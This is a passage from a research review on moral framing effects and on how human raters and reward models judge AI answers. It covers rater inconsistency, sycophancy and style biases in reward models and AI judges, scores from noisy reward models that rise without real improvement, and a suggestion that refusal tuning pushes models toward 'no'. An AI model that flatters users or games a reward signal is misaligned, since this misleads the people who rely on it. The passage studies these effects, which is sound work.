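Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie raise a different objection, arguing that a speaker's choice of words is a clue. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Similarly, an official who describes a program by the lives it will save may seem to be recommending it, and it is reasonable for a listener to take the hint.

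There are replies to both. The original problem includes an instruction to assume that the figures are the "exact scientific estimate", which makes "at least 200" a strained reading, though people who skim may adopt it anyway. McDonald and colleagues reply more generally that a framing effect does reveal unreliability when the two frames are equivalent, and they included only pairs with the same expected outcomes. But readers may still understand two frames differently when their literal content is equivalent, which is Mandel's objection. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to check how people interpreted the numbers.

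The argument that the wording hints at a recommendation is easier to answer for moral judgment. A hint may make it reasonable to favor a program, but it doesn't change how many people the program saves. If the wording was assigned at random, as in an experiment, it wasn't really a recommendation. Someone who followed the hint in both versions may have reasoned sensibly, but if only one program is right, at least one of their answers was wrong.

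People judge the switch case more harshly after seeing the footbridge case. Campbell and Kumar think this order effect occurs because people are trying to treat like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden (2024) point out in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that no direct evidence supports this explanation and that there are others. People might be updating their beliefs in light of the earlier case, or they might still be focusing on the causal structure that stood out in it.

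Whether the shift is an error depends partly on why people judge the switch case more harshly after seeing the footbridge case. If the footbridge case helps them notice a real similarity, the harsher judgment is an improvement, and the people who judged the switch case first, with nothing to compare it to, made the mistake. If the footbridge case only draws their attention to the victim, the harsher judgment is no better than the milder one. An experimenter can't tell which happened from the two averages alone.

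### Whether people agree on what matters

Asking people which features of a case matter might settle which differences are superficial. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake suggests that these judgments should be much more stable than verdicts on what to do. People may disagree about whether to turn the trolley, but it is hard to imagine anyone denying that the bystander's death counts against turning it, whatever order the cases are presented in.

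Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested this in a series of experiments. In one, 98 people read the disease problem with either the "saved" or the "die" wording. As usual, more people chose the sure program with the "saved" wording (66%) than with the "die" wording (20%). They then said whether four facts counted for or against the programs. The wording reliably changed their answers about only one of these facts. When the question said that 400 people would die under the sure program, 92% agreed that this counted against it, compared with 74% when the question said that the same 400 would not be saved. So, at least in this small sample, the wording affected people's judgments of what mattered less than it affected their choice of program.

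The trolley cases gave mixed results. Andow found no sign that people weighed the considerations differently when the case was about "you" instead of a stranger called Abigail. The order of the cases had some effect in two of three experiments. The effect was clearest when people were asked whether saving five people is "at least one moral reason" to redirect the trolley. Of those who saw the switch case first, 93% agreed, compared with 75% of those who had just read about pushing someone off a bridge.

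Some participants may have misunderstood what Andow was asking. In several of the experiments, about a quarter of them wouldn't agree that causing an innocent person's death counts against an act, perhaps because they took this as a question about whether the act was right overall. When 204 people judged both the switch and footbridge cases, 17% agreed in one case but not in the other that the death counted against acting, and 20% were inconsistent about the lives saved. There was no retest, so some of this is probably noise. (Moral particularists, who think that the same feature can count for one act and against another, might defend a difference between the two cases, but they would have no reason to defend one that depends on order.)

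Andow concludes that the burden of proof now lies with those who think judgments of relevance are too sensitive to framing. This seems generous, given that order shifted answers to the most carefully worded question by 18 points. Even complete agreement about what matters wouldn't prove people were right.

Demaree-Cotton's survey includes an experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich in which replacing a character's name with "you" had opposite effects on philosophers and non-philosophers. In the case, Jim can shoot one person to save several others. Among non-philosophers, 53% said that Jim was morally obligated to shoot, but only 19% said so when "you" replaced "Jim". Among philosophers, the figure rose from 9% for "Jim" to 36% for "you".

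Sinnott-Armstrong counts the identity of the person as morally irrelevant, so on his view both groups were swayed by a surface cue. Demaree-Cotton disagrees. When the person in the story is you, you know much more about that person's motives, how the killing would affect them and whether they could go through with it, and all of this may bear on what they ought to do. The two groups shifted in opposite directions, so it is hard to believe that both used this extra knowledge well. But the percentages can't settle the moral question of whether it is a mistake to hold yourself to a different standard from a stranger, and listing "you" as a surface cue assumes that it is.

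## What people respond to when they rate AI answers

Most of the experiments so far used short stories that researchers wrote to isolate one moral factor. People who rate AI answers read what language models wrote on whatever topics came up, and many of those answers have no moral content. When the topic is a moral question, the two answers being compared often differ in tone and detail as well as in what they recommend.

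Research on raters is newer and rougher than research on trolley cases. Ghafouri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether raters contradict themselves. They searched two existing datasets for people who had given different scores to the same or similar material.

### The two datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. People chose their own topics, though the instructions asked for some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", without being told what a good answer was. The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. The person then continued with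 the model they had rated highest, and rated two of its answers at each turn.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters all judged the same 150 requests to an AI system, with no answers attached, on a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests. A language model rewrote each of 5,692 source requests at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers picked 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle levels and never more than two from the same source.

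### Similar requests, different scores

PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests that were nearly the same. They used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Only seven pairs reached their similarity cutoff of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. One researcher judged that three pairs were the same request in different words, and that in each of the other four, one request was worse than the other. The first three pairs serve as an invariance test and the other four as a sensitivity test.

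On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate varied a lot between pairs:

| What both versions asked about | People who rated both | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where executives at a bank had studied | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to look for security flaws in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
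| How to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such gaps as direct evidence that people construct their judgments from the wording. But in the app pair, the average rating hardly changed, although more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points. The increases and decreases must have nearly cancelled out, so the wording didn't push people in a common direction. Much of the change in individual ratings could be retest noise, but we can't tell how much because nobody rated an identical request twice.

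The reactor pair looks more like a framing effect, because the average fell by 15 points, but the two requests may not be equivalent. One was about ignoring alarms and the other about getting as much power as possible, so a reader could see sabotage in the first and recklessness in the second. The way Li and colleagues built the dataset makes this more likely, because if both requests came from the same source, the language model had written them to differ in harm.

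On average, raters did fairly well on the sensitivity test, scoring the request that the researcher considered worse 5 to 23 points higher in all four pairs. Individuals were less reliable. By the definitions in the study's appendix, 27% of the paired ratings put the worse request more than 15 points higher, 65% put the two within 15 points of each other, and 8% put the worse request more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. That person may have misread the scale, a possibility Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't rule out.

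The study's broadest figure, that 36% of the PluriHarms pairs (240 of 673) were inconsistent, includes every gap of at least 15 points across all seven pairs. By my calculation, about 106 of the 240 are cases in which someone correctly gave the worse request a clearly higher score. A stricter count of only large gaps on equivalent pairs and clear reversals on the others comes to 78, or 11.6%.

### Identical answers, different scores

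PRISM allows a cleaner test because some people rated the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 closely matched pairs, of which 136 (19.9%) had scores that differed by at least 15 points. The prompts were identical in 135 of these, but the answers were identical in only 65. The other 71 pairs are weak evidence of inconsistency, since people can reasonably give different scores to different answers.

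The researchers then took the 44 pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and sorted them by what had probably gone wrong.

| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no real opinion to report | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Several standards applied, and the rater used different ones each time | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
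| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misused the scale | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater had a real view that wasn't yet firm | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all the cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, but none of the value-laden ones. They count this as some support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to help choose the category, so the pattern partly results from how they classified the cases. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, far too few to tell how consistently people rate answers to moral questions.

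Some of the gaps may also come from how PRISM collected ratings. From the second turn on, it showed two answers from the same model together, so a few of these identical answers may have been on the screen at the same time, although the researchers describe the two scores as coming from different occasions. One of the repeated messages is "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled," which few people would type twice. Four of the researchers' nine published examples include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, those people may have rated one copy and left the other alone.

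The study reports that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs, nearly three times the pooled rate of 19.9%. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs. The appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs above the same similarity threshold, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 54.9% of them, close to the median rater's rate. A set that large probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt. Four answers to an opening message make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000. If that is right, the 56.4% measures how often people scored two different answers at least 15 points apart, which is what Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do.

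Sliders may also make raters look less consistent than they are when choosing between answers. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 60 one day, and 60 and 40 the next, has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider is harder than choosing between answers and adds some noise.

### What happens without the least consistent raters

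Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores)

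Each random set has as many scores as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as among requests picked at random, and the researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But a high ratio can also reflect careful judgment. Suppose Ana gives every request about children 90 and every request about privacy 30. Her scores never vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Ben gives severe requests 90 and mild ones 30, whatever the theme, and each theme has as many mild requests as severe ones. His ratio is about 1. The filter would keep Ana and drop Ben, even though Ben considers what is being requested and Ana goes by theme. This is a concern for PluriHarms because Li and colleagues deliberately varied the level of harm.

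Raters with low ratios also gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled judgment more permissive. People like Ana could produce the same result if they treat whole topics as dangerous.

The 18.6% figure is probably too high because it seems to add two separate results. In the simulation described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 requests and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11, and the two results add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%. Some verdicts would change even between two random halves, especially with so many borderline requests. The researchers leave open whether filtering out less consistent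 raters would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the raters' inconsistencies, because these persist among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and because they depend on the framing and the type of content. The first point is a fair answer to the idea that a few careless people caused the problem. The second is weaker, because attention also depends on content. Greetings, thanks and similar messages account for 18 of the 44 repeated cases in PRISM, and a tired rater is most likely to skim these.

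Better recruiting probably wouldn't solve the problem, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers checked barely predicted who would be inconsistent by their measure.

So the study gives good reason to doubt a single harm score from one person. It gives much less reason to think that wording shifts raters as a group in one direction, since that happened in only one of the three pairs treated as equivalent, and that pair's equivalence is the most doubtful.

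### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

Raters' own explanations may also help show what they respond to. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether the choice blindness that Hall and colleagues had found with moral attitudes also affects people who compare AI answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

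People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Wu then used language models to compare each explanation with the two answers, and checked the comparisons by hand.

| What the person wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fit the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
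| Gave a reason too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

People clearly defended the rejected answer in only about a fifth of the cases. One person had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised a muddled answer that calls Lucifer a planet as "specific and accurate". A larger group gave reasons that matched their original choice even though the page showed something else, so they evidently remembered some of their real reasons.

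When raters didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, their explanations were as long as ordinary ones and took as long to write. Developers therefore have no obvious way to tell a remembered reason from an invented one. Reasons may still be useful in aggregate, since more of them traced back to the real choice than to the false one.

The experiment shows little about whether the first choices were good, because people made those choices with both answers in view, before the swap. A person can pick the better of two texts for a good reason and soon forget which text said what. Nine people who never objected during the task had still noticed the swaps and described them in a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that people who notice but stay silent would corrupt the training data as much as anyone else, but in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, and the developer records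 the original choice.

A less dramatic result says more about those original choices. They matched the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when coin flips would match 50% of the time. Suppose that every pair has one better answer and that everyone picks it with the same probability *q*. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 56.1% when *q* is about 67%. On that assumption, people picked the worse answer about a third of the time. The assumption is probably too simple, since many pairs may be close to a tie and people may want different things from an answer. Either way, one person's choice on one of these pairs is weak evidence about what the next person would choose.

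### When people prefer an AI's moral answer

Researchers also study what raters respond to by showing them moral judgments from people and from AI models, a method called a moral Turing test. In the original version, raters try to tell which author is the machine. In the comparative version, they say whose moral judgment is better.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with 286 American adults. Each person read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers had picked the best student passages from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first attempt. They didn't mention AI at first, and only seven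 people guessed that a machine had written any of the passages.

People rated GPT-4 higher than the student on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. The researchers call the overall effect large, but the preference was far from unanimous. For each quality, a person's score was the number of pairs in which they favored the student minus the number in which they favored GPT-4. The average score for agreement was −2.1, so people sided with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. The average was about −3 for intelligence and −1 for virtue, and compassion showed no reliable difference.

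In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both condemned the robber, so the verdict can't explain why someone would prefer one passage to the other. The student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent, hard-working person to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Someone might prefer GPT-4's passage because it sounds more educated, which would be a surface cue. But GPT-4 also kept closer to the facts, since nothing in the story is about the victim working hard.

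Length is another possible cue. Even with a length limit, GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer than the students' (405 characters on average against 324). Once people knew a machine had written half the passages, most could tell which ones. 70% said the passages differed in length, and 70% said they differed in word choice. These answers help explain how people recognized the machine's passages, but not why they had preferred them earlier. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate here, because people may use word choice to work out what a passage means and how good it is.

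Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found less evidence that style affects people's judgments. They collected yes-or-no verdicts with short reasons on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, then asked 230 other people whether they agreed. People agreed more with the human answers on everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, and more with the AI answers on "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five. They showed no reliable preference on "impersonal" dilemmas like the switch case. People agreed no more with longer answers than with shorter ones, and typos made no difference. When the researchers shortened one model's answers and added typos, the gap in agreement between human and AI answers didn't reliably change.

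Garcia and colleagues suggest that people value the AI's more deliberate reasoning in emotional cases. A simpler explanation is that people agreed with its verdicts, perhaps because they preferred answers that opposed killing. GPT-3.5 was much less willing to endorse a sacrifice in personal dilemmas than in impersonal ones, while the human answers changed less. People also tended to disagree with reasons that used words like "save" and "deaths" and to agree with reasons that used the word "murder". The measure of agreement combined the verdict and the reason, so it can't show which explanation is right, but agreeing with a verdict would still be a response to moral content.

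Both studies used models that are now old. People rated GPT-4's moral writing above a student's when they didn't know the source, and newer models would probably do at least as well.

### Whether it matters that an AI wrote the answer

Garcia and colleagues also asked people to guess who had written each answer. In every type of scenario, people agreed less with answers they *believed* came from an AI. This could be a penalty for AI authorship, but since these beliefs weren't randomly assigned, people may instead have guessed that an answer came from an AI because they disliked it. The researchers raise a similar possibility, that people may have credited answers they liked to a human.

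An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling people the source. Garcia and colleagues cite studies that did this with advertising copy and similar persuasive writing. People often rated the AI's work higher than the human work, and learning the source narrowed the gap by raising their ratings of the human work without lowering those of the AI's. If that carries over to moral answers, people may be generous to human authors more than they are hostile to AI.

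This bias may not matter much in ordinary comparison data, where both answers usually come from AI models and raters know it. If dislike of AI lowers both scores equally, the predicted choice stays the same. The bias would matter if one answer sounded more like a machine than the other. Garcia and colleagues found that people took formal words such as "additionally" as a sign of AI, so a rater might mark down a stiffly written answer whatever it recommends.

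### What predicts a rating

Another approach is to collect many ratings and look for features that predict them, as Li and colleagues did for PluriHarms. The content of a request, such as the kind of harmful act and the values at stake, accounted for 27% of the variation in harm scores. Traits of the rater, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, accounted for about 2%, or 7% once the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Requests that involved self-harm, crime or harm to children got higher scores than those that involved psychological or social harm.

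This is reassuring because it means people were responding to what a request was about. It doesn't show that they ignored the wording, since Li and colleagues didn't measure style. Most of the variation remains unexplained and could come from wording, noise or differences of opinion that the traits don't capture.

What people say they value in an AI model seems to be a poor guide to how they choose between answers. Before the conversations in PRISM, people rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, while whether the model reflected their values averaged only 54, with wide disagreement. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favorite model. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier ones. People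 may still be right about what they value, because if all four answers are fluent, even someone who cares a great deal about fluency has to choose on other grounds.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. This is worrying on moral questions. If Dana tells a model that she skipped her friend's move and sees nothing wrong with that, raters may prefer an answer that reassures her over one that gently disagrees, even though her opinion doesn't make skipping it right.

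Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' own stress also influences their ratings. Some people who compare answers may also spend long hours labeling disturbing material, and the strain could change what they reward, for example by making warm, validating answers more attractive. Unlike random mistakes, this effect wouldn't average out if a whole workforce were under the same strain for months. This is only a hypothesis so far, and the failed experiments on disgust and moral judgment are a reason for caution, although months of distressing work are very different from a single bitter drink.

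### Choosing between written principles

Developers could try to make raters more principled by giving them a list of principles, but such a list doesn't settle every choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls raters' freedom to decide which answer is better "alignment discretion" and compares it to judges' freedom in applying the law.

In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and three principles apply: be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce a patient's anxiety. An answer that lists every possible serious illness may be accurate but frightening, while one that tells the user to relax and get some sleep is calming but may be wrong. A rater who accepts all three principles still has to decide which comes first.

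To study this in real data, the researchers work out which answer each principle favors, and sort the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** every relevant principle favors the same answer.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favor different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle clearly favors either answer.

They applied this to HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset about safety. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), much of the data falls under conflict or indifference, where the rater must use discretion. Raters also disagreed with one another in some consensus cases. Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary when a rater goes against every relevant principle, and say this happens frequently.

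Calling raters' judgments "arbitrary" may be too harsh, because raters often work with few instructions and may never have seen the principles that the researchers used to judge them. People who accept a principle can also disagree about which answer it favors. Still, carelessness and inconsistent answers to repeated questions should be rare in clear cases, as they were on the easy comparisons in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiment. If raters often go against a real consensus, they are probably using standards that aren't on the list, and some of those could be surface cues.

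Conflict cases are different because principled people can disagree about them. Suppose one rater always puts accuracy above reducing anxiety and another always does the opposite. Each follows a stable rule that extends to new cases, but they will pick different answers to the tired user. A developer can't tell from that one pair of answers whether the raters have different priorities or one of them just liked the gentler tone.

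## What models learn from the raters' comparisons

If raters relied partly on surface cues such as length, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to do the same. It may rely on these cues more than the raters did, because length is easier to detect than moral merit. It may also rely on them less, if different raters favored different cues and the effects cancel out.

### When the better answer is also the longer one

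Suppose that just two things affect which of two answers a rater picks: how much better one is morally, and how much longer it is. The log-odds of picking answer A, meaning the natural logarithm of A's chance divided by B's chance, are then

log-odds of A = a × (moral difference) + b × (length difference)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score split into two parts, and training has to find the weights *a* and *b*. Suppose also that in every past pair the better answer was one unit better and one unit longer, and that raters picked it 80% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. As with the stories about broken promises, more than one rule fits the data, because any *a* and *b* with that sum give the same log-odds.

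| Weights | Past pairs: chance that the better, longer answer wins | New pair: chance that the better answer wins when it is shorter | Matched pair: chance that the longer of two equally good answers wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.4, b = 0 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| a = 0.7, b = 0.7 | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| a = 0, b = 1.4 | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In real data the better answer is sometimes shorter, which gives training some evidence of how much weight raters give to merit and to length. But a model that gets these weights wrong may lose little accuracy. If the better answer is longer in 950 of 1,000 pairs, a model that uses only merit will predict 800 of the raters' choices correctly, and a model that uses only length will predict 770. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a gap of three percentage points between a model that had learned something about morality and one that had learned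 only to prefer longer answers.

Matched pairs differ in only one feature, which makes the difference obvious. When two answers are equally good, the moral difference is zero, so the choice depends only on *b*. The last column of the table is an invariance test for a reward model.

### Five features of style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built matched pairs of answers for five features of style in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any quirks from rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people voted on each pair.

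They then gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on one public comparison dataset, and to three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models clearly favored features that people, on average, mildly disliked. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

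That figure may be somewhat too high. People could vote for a tie, and the study's formula seems to count a tie as a vote against the altered answer. A model that slightly preferred the altered answer would then appear to disagree with people who saw no difference. The pairs also weren't perfectly matched. In the study's example about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, which some readers might want to know.

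The average also hides large differences between features. The models came closest to copying people on structure, which here mostly means lists. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, when only one of the answers was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of the matched pairs. That looks like exaggeration, but people who judged the matched pairs liked structure about as much, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the pairs. Raters' taste for lists was probably stronger than the training data suggested, because in ordinary pairs other differences compete with it. (Whether that taste is a bias or a sensible preference is a separate question.)

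Jargon is a better example of exaggeration. Raters had chosen the answer with more technical language only 54.4% of the time in the training data, and people liked jargon even less in the matched pairs. Yet the reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of those pairs, which is worse than chance. Perhaps technical language often came with real expertise in the training data, so the models learned to reward the language as well as the expertise. They did equally badly on vagueness, scoring answers with many broad claims above answers with a few specific ones.

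People favored the flattering answer about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. The language models acting as judges favored it 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing human raters with them could make a model more flattering.

To reduce these effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. Retraining on these pairs cut the models' average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed their scores on a general benchmark, though it didn't help with every feature.

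| Feature | What the altered answer about exercise does | Change in disagreement with people after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Says that exercise "supports health" without saying how | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | Replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis" | −17.1 points |
| Length | Makes the same points in a much longer sentence | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Praises the user's "insightful question" | +3.8 points |
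| Structure | Turns a sentence into a numbered list | +4.7 points |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the models had favored structure no more than people did and flattery slightly less. The method makes this likely because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new pairs, which trains a model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. In the worked example, this would push *b* below zero. To push *b* toward zero, a developer would have to add the feature to winning answers as often as to losing ones.

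### Reward models trained on random labels

Some of a reward model's reliance on length may not come from raters at all. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs, from none to half. When half the labels are swapped at random, they contain no information about what raters liked, so one might expect the resulting scores to be random too. Instead, the scores followed length more closely. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. (Wu uses different symbols for these figures, so they may be different kinds of correlation, which makes the size of the increase uncertain.)

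Wu's experiment doesn't establish why this happens. Length may be one of the most prominent differences between texts for a model that already knows a language, so even arbitrary training produces scores that vary with it. Whatever the reason, raters who contradict themselves could make a reward model rely more on length even if none of them cares about it. The effect should be much smaller with realistic amounts of noise, because half is the most extreme case.

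The usual accuracy check is not very sensitive to wrong labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller of Wu's two models was still above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It had halved in the smaller model when 16% of the labels were swapped, and in the larger one when 33% were.

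To test how this would affect a model's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The answers selected using the reward model trained on random labels were no better than chance, according to the reward model trained on clean labels. But the scores from the model trained on random labels kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

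Wu also found that swapping 30% of the labels did far more damage when the swaps were concentrated on close pairs than on clear ones. This may be a concern for human labels, because people are least consistent on close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while an inconsistent rater would still pick the better answer some of the time.

### Whether models keep their verdicts when the question changes

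Reward models score answers, but users interact with the language models trained on those scores. It therefore also matters whether these language models give the same moral verdict when a question is reworded. Rewording changes people's verdicts too, so studies that test both people and models are especially useful.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and a representative US sample of 285 people. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When good consequences conflicted with a moral rule, both tended to favor doing nothing, the models more strongly.

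In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models leaned toward answering "no", a bias that people didn't share. Suppose Dana asks whether she should help her friend move, and later asks whether she should stay at home instead. A model that leans toward "no" may tell her to stay at home the first time and to help the second time. The models showed the same biases in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

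People in these experiments didn't lean toward "no", so the models can't have copied that habit from people's moral judgments in any simple way. The researchers looked for the habit's source by comparing versions of the model Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot favored both inaction and "no". The version without that tuning showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's responses in psychology experiments.

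So the tuning probably introduced the biases, at least in this family of models. Whether the raters were responsible is less clear, because chatbot tuning usually also includes example answers and the developer's own safety rules. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests might also become more likely to answer "no" in ordinary dilemmas.

Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers aren't enough to detect or avoid such biases. That seems right, whatever the source of the biases, because a rater who sees only one of Dana's questions can't tell that the model would say the opposite if she asked differently. Cheung and colleagues go further in a passage that 404 Media quotes, warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

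### What a one-word answer measures

A model that answers "no" to both of Dana's questions may be biased toward the word "no", toward whichever option comes last, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these tendencies in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option came first, and whether the options were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Each tendency can range from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no effect.

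Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had the largest apparent yes-no bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options. With neutral labels, the model was hardly more likely to reject a proposal than to accept it. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a strong tendency to accept whatever the question proposed when the labels were neutral (+0.42). An aversion to the word "yes" presumably hid this tendency when the question was only reversed, so Luna's apparent bias was just −0.08 and it looked like one of the most consistent models.

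As with people, the wording mattered most on dilemmas where a model had no clear preference, and hardly at all where it did.

The models' answers were also fairly consistent when Huang avoided yes-or-no questions. Their ratings of each action were similar across 24 versions of the rating question, and the decisions they gave in their own words matched those ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from forcing a one-word answer. This is a bigger problem for developers who use one-word verdicts to test or supervise models than for people who ask for advice in ordinary conversation. Huang didn't run the same tests on people, so the results can't show whether models or people are more consistent.

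Letting models reason before answering often helped. It moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 points closer to zero, though other models improved less or only in some respects. Even trivial changes can affect models that answer less carefully. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

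The same caution applies to a study of negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether 16 models agreed or disagreed with statements about 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's disability, and the statement is either that he should rob a store or that he should not. A model counted as endorsing the robbery if it agreed that he should or disagreed that he should not.

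| Models | Endorsed the action when the statement said "should" | Endorsed the action when the statement said "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements, whether the wording was "should" or "should not", so they hadn't become more favourable to robbery when a statement advised against it. Human coders who read a sample of the responses found that 39 of the 102 apparent endorsements, or 38%, weren't real ones. In 25 of those, the model's reasoning opposed the action that its one-word answer seemed to support. After this correction, all the models together supported the action in about 34% of their responses to "should" and 26% of their responses to "should not". The coded sample was small, but it suggests that negation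 changes the models' one-word answers much more than their opinions. The answer format also made the models give a verdict before their reasons. Elkins and Chun didn't test people, who might have trouble with some of the same negatives.

### More consistent without better judgment

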